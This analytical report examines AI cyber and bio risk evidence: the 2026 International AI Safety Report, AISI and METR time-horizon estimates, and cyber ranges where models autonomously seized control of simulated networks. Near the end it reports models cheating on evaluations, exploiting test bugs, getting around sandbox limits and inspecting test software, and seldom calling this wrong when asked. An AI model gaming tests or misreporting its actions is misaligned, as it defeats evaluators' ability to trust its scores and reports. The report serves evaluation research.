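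The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. The 2026 edition makes clear that the First Key Update's claim about models beating 94% of experts at virology troubleshooting rested on a single model, OpenAI's o3. It also cites an Anthropic study in which models without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Two earlier studies, by RAND and OpenAI, had found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues point out that these were small, had potentially unrepresentative participants and soon became outdated.

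That account suggests that newer models had begun to help novices where older ones had not. It does not include Active Site's trial, in which novices with models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without. The evidence of practical help therefore looked stronger to readers in February 2026 than it would have with the trial included.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested models even less for chemical risks than for biological ones. The edition's chart of weapons-related tests uses only results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers publish such results in varying detail or withhold them as too sensitive. The edition lists biological defences, including screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance and better ventilation, but gives no figures for how much protection they would provide.

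### How much rests on AISI and METR

The Safety Report's reference list suggests that the report does not mostly repeat AISI's findings, even though AISI staff work in its secretariat. The sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks introduce 160 new sources, of which AISI published three and METR published one (2.5% in total). All four are in the cyber section.

They support three claims:

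- Tests can understate risk when a model fails at a point where a person could easily help. AISI's results from May 2024 support this, alongside two other studies.
- Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. The sources are AISI's guide to such experiments and METR's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.
- Attackers can run open-weight models offline, beyond anyone's oversight. An AISI post is one of two sources.

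The first two concern the limits of testing, and the third concerns access to models. None of the ten key findings in the two sections depends on AISI or METR data. The count is by publisher, so it would miss a paper that AISI staff wrote with researchers elsewhere. METR matters more in the chapter on general capabilities, which takes a seven-month doubling time from METR's work on software tasks.

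On cyber and biology, the Trends Report and the 2026 edition are largely independent, so their agreement that models had become better at finding vulnerabilities is meaningful evidence. The 2026 edition depends much more on industry. Companies wrote or co-wrote at least 40 of the 160 sources, including most of the evidence on how attackers use AI. AISI's tests are useful here because a government body ran them.

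### Attacks with many stages

The International AI Safety Report said that AI systems used for cyberattacks "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Models ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. Bengio and colleagues added that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world.

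The key findings include a stronger version of this claim, that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously". A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence for that, since criminals rarely publish their methods and a victim may be unable to tell whether a person was directing the software. The evidence for the claim about reliability is better, but its four sources, dated from August 2023 to July 2025, were already about 7 to 30 months old when the edition appeared. The edition also cites one of them, from January 2025, as evidence that models can probe networks for weaknesses on their own in a laboratory.

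AISI estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, so it grows by about 80% in seven months and more than thirteenfold in 30. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of such delays, because AISI measured separate tasks instead of whole attacks. Still, the 2023 study was weak evidence about the models available in early 2026.

The claim was reasonable for its time. The Trends Report, which used newer data, also found that models did poorly on the later stages of a simulated network. But in April 2026, about two months after the edition came out, AISI began reporting that models had completed simulated network attacks from start to finish. The models did not succeed every time, so whether they could do this "reliably" remained arguable for a while, but the edition no longer described what the best models could do.

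Readers who saw the claim in the press had little warning that it might go out of date so soon. TechInformed (2026) reported in the present tense that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not reliably run long attacks without people. Bengio and colleagues give their evidence cut-off in the introduction, some 40 pages before the section on cyberattacks. A security team using the claim to plan its defences for 2026 would have needed that date beside the claim.

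## How AISI revised its estimate of the pace of cyber progress

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and it then published that figure in the Trends Report. By February 2026, it had shortened its internal estimate to 4.7 months. When AISI published the new estimate in May, two models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were already well above even this faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

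### From task lengths to a time horizon

The calculation starts with the time human experts need for each task in the narrow cyber suite, which AISI has partly measured and partly estimated. AISI borrowed its method from the non-profit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when experts work at different speeds, METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that one expert finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task.

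The curve that the tester then fits to a model's success rates is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. It smooths out a ragged pattern, because models fail at some things people do quickly and manage others that people find hard. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from five minutes to ten counts as much as the step from five hours to ten. If *t* is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

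*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*₅₀)^β).

Here *h*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives both values for each model.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives (*t*/*h*₅₀)^β = 1/4, and so

*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ / 4^(1/β).

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 2, it is half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of 64 minutes with β at 1. (AISI does not give β for this model, so the 64 minutes is only an illustration.)

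The formula also explains why AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both levels of reliability. If β is about the same for every model, the two horizons differ by about the same factor each time and so double at about the same rate. METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, but it does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. With β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes has a 99% horizon of 39 seconds.

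A horizon of 16 minutes describes how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's software tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose task is of a kind the model solves reliably could therefore depend on it much more than its horizon suggests.

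### From horizons to a doubling time

The exponential curve that AISI fits through the best models' horizons has the form

*H*(*m*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*).

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time.

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a doubling time of eight months gives 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after a year. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes. After two years, in late 2027, an official who planned around the eight-month estimate would expect models to manage about two hours of work, while the 4.7-month estimate implies about nine hours, more than a full working day. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since Sonnet 4.5 was slightly behind the best models.

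### Why eight months became 4.7

AISI describes the new figure as an acceleration. By February it had results from newer models, but it had also changed the curve's starting date. The November curve went back to at least early 2023, while the February curve started in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

Measuring a trend from a later starting date can shorten the estimated doubling time considerably, even without new data. This happened in the Lyptus Research estimates that The Decoder reported. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's update to its software results, shows the same effect.

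| Estimate | Tasks | Counting from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 or before | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR | Mostly software | 2019 | 6.4 months (196 days) |
| METR | Mostly software | 2023 | 4.3 months (131 days) |
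| METR | Mostly software | 2024 | 2.9 months (89 days) |

AISI does not say how much of the fall in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 comes from the new models and how much from the later start. Fitting a curve to the November data from late 2024 onward would have separated the two effects. Without that fit, progress may well have already been much faster than eight months per doubling when the Trends Report came out.

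The later start is defensible, because reasoning models changed how developers improve their systems and older models may not predict newer ones well. But a short window contains few models, and choosing it after seeing progress speed up tends to exaggerate the change.

The cause also affects how long the faster pace might last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the faster growth since 2024 is real but will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of developers' spending on computing power. Developers can multiply that spending many times over only while it is small. The two models of April 2026 instead showed a faster pace.

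### What the estimate rests on

The fit uses only a small number of models. To see whether any of them drives the result, AISI left out one model at a time and recalculated. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which in the worked example means a horizon of between 84 and 122 minutes after a year. So no single model explains why the figure is well below eight months. (This check covers the trend before Mythos Preview.)

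The range leaves out some of the uncertainty, because every recalculation used the same tasks. METR's experience suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of models. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed faulty ones, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Revising the tasks shortened METR's estimate by about a fifth, whereas leaving out any one model shortened AISI's by at most 13%.

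AISI's suite has the fewest tasks at the lengths where the newest models are strongest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six. METR similarly has measured times for only five of its 31 long tasks. Timing an expert for a whole day is expensive, and the expert may fail the task. Errors in the estimated lengths of these few tasks could therefore distort the trend.

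AISI shows the uncertainty in each horizon by resampling. A thousand times, it draws tasks and runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. Some draws include the hardest task several times and others leave it out, so the spread of results shows how much the horizon depends on a few tasks. But resampling cannot add kinds of long task that the suite lacks, and AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might contain long tasks that are harder or easier for models than the six now in the suite.

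### How the figure compares with METR's

AISI also used METR's results to calculate a doubling time for software tasks. At 80% reliability, and counting from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, it got 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. These figures are close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

The agreement is useful because the tests differ in two ways. METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering and machine learning tasks, with some cybersecurity. METR checks that models have enough tokens to do their best, whereas AISI stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens. However, both estimates use the same method and many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect both.

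METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days since 2024 is much shorter than the 4.2 months AISI derived from METR's data. METR's estimate covers a period that starts earlier and uses 50% reliability, and METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after publishing the estimate. No one has set out how much each difference contributes to the gap. For recent years, METR's data support doubling times from about three months to a little over four, all shorter than AISI's estimate for cyber.

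Other cyber estimates are less solid than AISI's. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reviewed the study that found a doubling time of about five months. In that study, each model attempted each task only once, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance rather than timings of professionals, and all the data on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts and limited models to two million tokens. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours.

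Estimates of the horizon's doubling time that focus on recent models fall in a fairly narrow range, from about three to six months. The horizons vary from minutes to hours depending on the tasks, the level of reliability and the token budget, so the evidence is much better on how fast the horizon is growing than on how long it is.

### When models pass every test

A model's horizon is the point at which it starts to fail too often, so testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails in order to measure it. By April 2026, AISI was running out of such tasks. The Decoder reported that the first version of Mythos Preview AISI tested succeeded on about 95% of beginner tasks, 85% of apprentice tasks and 73% of expert tasks. The newer version completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time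 once AISI removed the limit.

This breaks the calculation, which finds the horizon that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. If a model fails some long tasks, too long a horizon makes those failures improbable, so the best estimate is finite. If the model passes every long task, a longer horizon always fits at least as well, so the data set no upper limit. If a model fails a few short puzzles and passes all the long ones, its fitted success rate does not even fall as tasks get longer, so there is no meaningful point at which it drops through 80%.

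Six tasks are also too few to show that a model is reliable. If a model can solve 80% of all hacking tasks of this length, and AISI's six are a random sample, it would still solve all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A model that can solve only half of such tasks would solve all six less than 2% of the time. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that the 50% horizon is longer than these tasks, but weak evidence about the 80% horizon, which AISI reports. Running each task more often would not make up for the small number of tasks.

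AISI can still calculate horizons for now because its token limit causes failures that would not otherwise happen. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are so high that horizons "become impossible to calculate". Limiting tokens is a reasonable way to compare models, but the result partly measures how efficiently a model uses them. GPT-5.5, for example, failed on the six longest tasks only when it ran out of tokens.

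METR reached the limit of what its own tasks could measure at the same time. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a later case, in which GPT-6 Astra had to solve tasks without writing out its reasoning. The model came so close to solving the whole suite that researchers could only place its 50% horizon between eight minutes and one hour, a range of nearly three doublings.

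A test suite that is too easy for the best models can still be used to rank weaker ones. In July, the AI Security Institute found on its narrow tasks that GLM-5.2, the best at hacking of the open-weight models it had tested, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older.

### The trend with a larger token budget

AISI's later work examined how performance changes when models can use more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from ten models on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

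A model counted as "still improving" if its success rate rose by one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. With 355 attempts per model, two successes that came only in the second half of the token budget would have been enough to meet it. The result therefore shows that performance had not yet levelled off at 50 million tokens, but it does not show that a larger budget would have improved it much.

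AISI reported in July that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because it is longer than any task AISI had described in the suite two months earlier.

AISI also modified the fit behind these estimates. For each budget, it counts only the successes a model reached within that budget, and it penalises extreme values when fitting the logistic curve. The penalty keeps the horizon finite when a model rarely fails, but the fewer the failures, the more the estimate depends on the penalty strength the tester chose. METR's March 2026 correction concerned a penalty of this kind and was large enough to affect its published measurements.

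Even at 2.5 million tokens, two hours was a big jump from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025. A doubling time of 4.7 months would have given about 45 minutes by April 2026, and a doubling time of eight months would have given about 29 minutes. Some of the gap comes from the change of method and from Sonnet 4.5 being just behind the leading models, so it is only a rough measure of how far the newest models exceeded the trend.

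AISI found that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, but it has not converted this into a new doubling time. Applying the same ratio to the 4.7-month trend would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months. However, AISI measured the 60% over a different period, the year to mid-2026, in which the two exceptional models strongly affect the trend. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 contains no newer estimate.

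To explain why newer models gain more from a large token budget, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of progress: solving tasks that earlier models could not, solving them more consistently, and using fewer tokens. Newer models improved in all three ways on the cyber tasks, and the first two gains were greatest on the hardest tasks. A low token limit therefore hides the most important part of the progress, since an inefficient old model and a capable new one may both run out of tokens on the same hard task. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

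The right budget for an estimate depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results at low budgets are more relevant to misuse by people with little money. A ministry worried about foreign intelligence services should therefore give more weight to the 14-hour figure than to the two-hour one, even though the 14-hour figure has a weaker statistical basis. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to identify the smallest budget beyond which a model completes no new tasks.

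### Objections to the time horizon

Some critics think the method itself produces the steady trend. *How to game the METR plot*, another post on LessWrong, argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees it, since a new model that solves even one more task will appear to continue the trend. The post adds that METR mostly tests models it expects to advance the frontier, on the kinds of tasks that developers are trying to improve at.

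A METR employee, speaking personally, replied to the post by saying that many other curves fit the success rates about as well and give the same exponential growth. METR had also found that an exponential fitted its horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did. The reply is convincing on the main point, because the logistic curve only converts one model's results into a horizon. It cannot explain why each new model solves longer tasks than the last, and if progress had stalled, the horizons would have stopped growing. The complaint about developers' priorities is harder to dismiss, because if companies train hardest on tasks that a computer can check, horizons on those tasks will grow faster than models' ability to do messier work.

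The objection that these estimates are imprecise is even stronger. METR's enlarged suite gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, and even that is more precise than the previous suite's estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses such numbers sensibly. Its author had expected the best software horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The author took this as a sign that the forecast was too cautious, but did not take the 12 hours literally, because there are few long tasks and the human times for them are more often guesses.

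Cheating can make a horizon almost meaningless. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, METR (2026) found that the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule could affect the estimate more than a year or more of progress. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff read the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results to check that cheating has not inflated the results.

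In a July 2026 note, METR itself describes an alternative to a horizon at a fixed budget (METR, 2026). The "expenditure horizon" is the largest sum at which a model still does at least as well as a person who has the same money to spend. If *s*_A(*x*) is the model's score after spending *x* and *s*_H(*x*) is the person's, the expenditure horizon is the largest *x* for which *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*). For example, if a model finds more flaws than a hired hacker when each has $100 to spend, the same number at $5,000, and fewer above that, its expenditure horizon is $5,000.

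This measure is useful for judging attackers because it shows when a criminal group would do better to pay for a model than for a specialist. It also uses the model's whole performance curve, so the tester does not have to pick a token limit. But it requires measuring what human hackers achieve at many levels of spending, which is far more work than timing them once. It also has no finite value for a model that beats people at every price. METR suggests that a simpler ratio, the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the model's cost, would still work in that case.

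None of these measures accounts for the difference between a tidy test and real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. This difference may matter less for breaking into a system, where success is often obvious, than for staying hidden or choosing what to steal. AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real attack, but AISI does not calculate horizons from them because it had only two as of May 2026.

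## Simulated network attacks in 2026 and the warning drawn from them

By spring 2026, the best models were passing almost every separate hacking task AISI gave them, so AISI relied more on cyber ranges to find out what they could do. In April, a model finished a range called The Last Ones for the first time. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. The National Cyber Security Centre published a warning to British organisations the same day.

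### Why AISI builds whole networks

AISI had started to move away from single tasks well before those tasks became too easy for models. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute began with adapted versions of public capture-the-flag challenges, but that these lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. AISI wanted networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

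In a range, the model has to choose where to go next, keep track of what it has found and recover from dead ends, none of which matters much in a task with a single flag. This probably explains some of the gap between the two kinds of test in the Trends Report.

In July 2026, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. Ranges are slow to build and need specialists, so AISI has only a few, compared with the 96 tasks in its narrow suite. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from an American security company, quotes AISI thanking the company for its work in designing and building the earlier ranges.

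### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, along a route the builders left open. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In the tests it described in July, AISI gave most models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, which is 40 times its usual limit for narrow tasks.

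Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten runs. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished in six of ten. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten runs. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates these results to 13 May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. gentic.news reports that it did so in two of ten runs, while Yellow reports three.

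A difference of one run means nothing at this sample size, and even Mythos Preview's improvement from three completed runs to six is weak evidence on its own. If the nine successes in 20 runs had been split at random between its two versions, the later one would have had six or more about 18% of the time. The later version probably was better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but ten runs are too few to show by how much.

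A long chain of steps also makes small improvements look large. If a model has the same chance *p* of completing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is *p*³². A model that finishes 30% of the time has *p* = 0.963, and one that finishes 60% of the time has *p* = 0.984, so the completion rate doubles when the reliability of each step rises by about two percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them, but they show why a range can go from unbeaten to beaten quickly without a similarly large improvement in the underlying skills. An attacker would still benefit fully from the higher completion rate, because only a finished attack gets the data.

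AISI counts the steps a model completes, so unfinished runs are also informative. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall like this because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't carry out a long plan. Defenders would like to know which, since a better scaffold might fix the second problem without a new model.

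### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated office network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders tried to make it secure, and the main change from The Last Ones is that they did not deliberately include a way to break in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security architecture. The work took five months.

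The network has separate corporate, management and research domains. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The models had a connection to the network but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

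| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

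Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²), so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this network is very probably higher than 78%. More runs would narrow the estimate, but would not show how well the model does on other networks.

The best-known figure, 5 hours and 18 minutes, is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run, which cost an estimated $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with this run, and Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) uses its time in the headline. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The fastest run may matter most to an attacker who can start many at once, but the median is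 more useful to a defender who wants to know what a typical attempt looks like.

Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it. The useful comparison would be with how long skilled people take to attack the same network.

A criminal group could easily afford $168. For comparison, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The median successful run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, far above the old limit of 2.5 million used for most of AISI's published trend lines. A test with that limit would have missed this result.

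AISI was most struck by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling this "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The range explains some of the novelty, because a model has little reason to do research when there is a planted route and known techniques are often enough. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so some of the novelty also seems to come from the newer models.

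OpenAI's safety rules set two alternative conditions for its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches it by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". According to Thesis9, AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating that OpenAI gave its newer models. The result supports the second condition, since the models had only a goal and no planted route, but it isn't relevant to the first, which concerns many real systems.

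### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter controls on hacking requests and extra vetting for security professionals who want fewer refusals. Zero Energy therefore does not show how hard it would be for a criminal with an ordinary account to use the model in this way.

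The models also had an advantage that AISI had not intended, because a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Real attackers often get such a foothold from a stolen password or a deceptive email, so the scenario is realistic. However, it differs from breaking in from outside, and that distinction is missing from the headlines about cracking a hardened network.

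Automated protection ran on the machines, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or cut off compromised machines while the models worked. Such a team could make a large difference to a run that lasts 15 hours. An attack that started at six in the evening would continue until the next morning, so a company would have many chances to interrupt it if it had night staff, but almost none otherwise.

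*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives some reason to think that evasion is a weak point. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore clearly improved on the skills that Zero Energy rewards, but not on evasion, which Zero Energy leaves out.

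Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's result for the same model. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". AISI had to turn off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well on its virtual machines, and its systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Irregular's targets may have had fewer such gaps. The tests may also have differed in token budget, scaffold or starting position, which could explain the conflicting results. Until someone runs the same model on both sets of targets, "hardened" is better read as what the builders intended than as a measured level of security.

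The network is small and has no real users, accumulated old software or cloud services, and AISI says the lack of cloud services is unusual today. A larger company's network is harder to navigate, but the company also has more forgotten machines and careless employees, so it is hard to say whether the small size made the test easier or harder than a real attack.

The models also had no internet access and no human help, which could have held them back. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results, and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the network it tested, but it would be a mistake to treat the results as a floor for attacks on real companies, where security staff may respond and the attacker may have to start outside the network.

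### Three ranges and no common scale

The results on the three ranges look like a steep trend.

| Range | Network | Planted route | Best result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended | Yes | 6 of 10 (May) |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Yes | 3 of 10 (May) |
| Zero Energy | Research company, hardened | No | 12 of 12 (December) |

The table gives the best results that AISI is known to have published, so the newer models may well do better on the first two ranges. It still shows that by the end of the year, models were beating a network that its builders had made much more secure than the one that stopped almost every model in the spring. AISI says that it repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero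 Energy to withstand attacks for much longer.

Ranking cyber ranges by difficulty is not enough to measure a rate of progress. According to Thesis9, AISI admits that it cannot put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the models of late 2026 improved faster than those of the spring, or whether the new range was easier for an AI than its builders thought. AISI's surprise fits both explanations. Time horizons have faults, but they measure every task in human working time, so AISI could calculate a doubling time from them.

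Even a simple percentage is useful if the tasks stay the same. On one set of expert-level tasks, gentic.news reports 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are close together, and both are well ahead of GPT-5.4. But on The Last Ones, gentic.news reports Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by three runs to two. Neither difference between these two models is large enough to show which is better at hacking.

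On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra never failed in a completed run, whereas the same two models scored 94% and 100% in Irregular's simulated network attacks. The much larger gap on Zero Energy is hard to interpret, because the same underlying improvement could produce both results. The gap would be small in Irregular's scenarios if both models could complete most of them, and total on Zero Energy if it required an ability that only the newer model had. A pass-or-fail test gives the most information when models pass it some of the time, and no model that AISI has reported on Zero Energy did.

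Zero Energy is more like a real company because it has no planted attack route, but this makes the measurement problem worse. AISI can count steps on The Last Ones because its builders laid out the 32 steps themselves. Zero Energy has no agreed list of steps, so a failed run is harder to score. It is also harder to estimate how long a person would need for an attack that nobody has planned. Step counts and human time estimates are the two simplest ways to compare a range with other tests.

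Cost and time can partly distinguish models that always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but the newer model needed about 60% less money and 64% less time. AISI could track these figures on a fixed range for years after models stop failing it. However, the figures measure efficiency and would not show whether a model could successfully attack a harder network.

Comparing models on the same range is more reliable than comparing results across ranges. AISI used same-range comparisons in July to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but it called the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow suite because there were so few of them. All three models whose Zero Energy results AISI has reported come from OpenAI. AISI plans to test other companies' models, which would at least show whether the jump is specific to OpenAI or industry-wide.

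### Cheating on cyber tasks

In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating had attempted it. According to Constantin, AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly forbidden by the rules. Models searched the web for answers, got around the limits of their test environment, and examined the software that ran the test.

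| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 475 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

(The run counts are calculated from the published percentages.) When AISI later asked the models about their actions, they described them as wrong less than half the time. A tester therefore cannot rely on a model to report its own shortcuts and has to look for them.

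The effect of cheating on scores depends on how many of the attempts worked. Suppose a model passes 70% of its 475 runs and cheats in 60 of them. If none of the 60 produced a pass, its score is accurate, or even slightly low, because the model wasted those runs. If all 60 did, and the model would otherwise have failed them, its score without cheating is about 57%. The possible error is 13 percentage points, several times larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on expert tasks. Cheating can easily change the ranking of two similar models.

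Cheating is less of a threat to the trend, because a steady rate of it inflates the scores of old and new models alike and has little effect on how fast they rise. Cheating rates for the three OpenAI models show no clear direction from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The argument is weaker for earlier models. If the models of 2023 rarely cheated because they lacked the ability, some of the measured progress since then could be progress in finding loopholes. The main protection against this is that AISI reads transcripts before it publishes a score.

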